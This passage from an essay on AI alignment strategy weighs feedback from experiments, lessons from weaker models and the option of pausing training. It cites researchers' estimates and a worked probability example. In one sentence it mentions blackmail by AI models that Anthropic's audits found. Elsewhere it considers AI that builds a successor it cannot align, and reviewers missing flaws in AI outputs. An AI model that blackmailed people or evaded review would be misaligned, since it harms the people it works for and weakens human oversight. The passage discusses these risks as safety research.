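Models look far better where experiments produce a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI development. The models chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best expert attempts and was 2.3 times as efficient (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could match an expert's result with less than half the computing time for experiments.

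The two tests differ in too many ways to show that models are worse at safety research than at other research. Without a better measure of which proposals are good, it's hard to tell whether the low scores on proposals reflect poor judgement by the models, unreliable labels or both. Developers can use scores like Sherburn's to make agents better at building more capable AI, which is why Griffin worries that safety research will fall behind.

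### Practising on weaker models

Many researchers hold a position between relying on feedback and relying on prediction. They think developers can learn from mistakes with weak models and use those lessons to predict how stronger models will turn out. Developers would then need to succeed on the first try only with the first system that could do irreversible harm.

Christiano has defended this position by separating two claims that people often conflate. Christiano accepts that developers must succeed on the first critical attempt, but rejects the claim that they can't learn anything useful from experiments before then. Researchers can study small-scale versions of alignment failures and set standards for interpretability that current methods don't yet meet. The danger, in Christiano's view, is that nothing forces developers to solve the problem before they go ahead, and that they have no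 clear way to tell which small-scale versions resemble the real failures.

In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith describes a way to use this practice. Developers would first aim for AI that does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence and is probably much easier. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs. AI agents doing that research could then test and improve the methods people use to judge more conceptual research, which people can often check only by thinking carefully.

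Critics of the plan expect that some generation of AI will eventually be able to build its successor but not align it, because progress in building more capable models is easier to verify than progress in aligning them.

Harms considers a favourable version of the problem, in which the AI is roughly as clever as a very able person, mostly accepts correction, and thinks in words that people can read. Interpretability experts study it constantly, and the humans in charge are very cautious. Harms gives the project rough odds of 75% of surviving the risk of a sudden jump in ability, 50% for hidden problems, and 30% for confusion about the goal. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three failures is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. These odds are tentative, and Harms considers the attempt reckless, but an 11% chance of success is still far from the certain failure that Wentworth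 expects.

A commenter replied that people who try to learn about something hidden from something easier to observe usually misunderstand how the two are related. The commenter added that an observation may even be as likely to move their beliefs in the wrong direction as in the right one, in which case they should ignore it. This is the central disagreement with Millidge, who allows the controller to be crude but requires each correction to push in the right direction.

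A backwards thermometer in the heated room shows why the direction matters. Suppose the room is at 15 degrees and the target is 20, but the thermometer reads 25. A controller that corrects half the measured error at each step turns the heater down, and the room goes to 12.5 degrees and then 8.75, which leaves the occupants worse off than if they had no thermometer.

For some errors, evidence from existing models is a much better guide than chance. Chen and colleagues' methods carried over to larger models, and Anthropic's changes to its training reduced the blackmail that its audits had found. But in all of these cases, people could check the results on the stronger model. The middle position needs lessons to carry over to a model whose behaviour people can't check, and successes on weaker models aren't much evidence that they will.

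Suppose a training method has worked on 30 models in a row, and this record implies about a 3% chance of failure on another model of the same kind. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the next model differs in a way that makes the record irrelevant, in which case the method fails half the time. The overall chance of failure is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 12%. A record ten times as long might cut the 3% to 0.3%, but the overall chance would still be about 10%.

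To reduce the 20%, developers need evidence about what changes between models. They could write down forecasts of how the next model will behave, including any new kinds of misbehaviour, and check them while that model is still safe to test. A theory that repeatedly predicted surprises correctly would deserve more trust than a long run of successes. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a related experiment with finished research projects. Researchers would train agents on various easier tasks, then test them on problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, so that the answers exist but the agents haven't seen them. This would show which kinds of training carry over to difficult research, at least for problems that people have solved.

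### Leaving a model untrained

Developers can decide not to train the model if neither feedback nor prediction is good enough. The four-premise argument omits this option. It concludes that developers need prediction because feedback fails, which follows only if they will train the model anyway.

Deciding to wait also takes some foresight, but less than training a safe model does. Developers need a forecast accurate enough to rule out disaster before they go ahead, and recognising that they lack one is enough to justify waiting. Officials could have applied the same standard to leaded petrol in 1925.

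Carlsmith lists never building superintelligence among the options if neither humans nor AI systems can solve the alignment problem. Another is to wait until human researchers' abilities can be enhanced. Carlsmith supports cautious work on enhancement but thinks it may take longer than companies and governments are willing to wait. Even unsuccessful alignment research could give people a reason to stop, by producing evidence that the problem is too hard to solve.

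The main objection to a halt is that it may not be feasible. Millidge considers a general halt very unlikely, given how much companies have invested and how quickly the technology is spreading, and Carlsmith also doubts that the world could sustain a long pause. A company that stops alone no longer risks causing a disaster itself, but its competitors may continue with less care. This is a reason to seek agreements that cover everyone, but it doesn't make an unsafe training run safer.

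A decision to stop is also easier to make before the results start to look good. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that early successes in automating safety research could make people complacent while leaving little margin for error. It recommends deciding in advance at what point to stop, perhaps just before AI systems take over the research from people. To see how close that point is, its author proposed giving safety researchers AI outputs with undisclosed flaws and counting how many they find. If researchers missed fairly simple flaws, developers would have little reason to trust their review of more complex work. The author now thinks the experiment mostly doesn't work in its current form, though something similar might.
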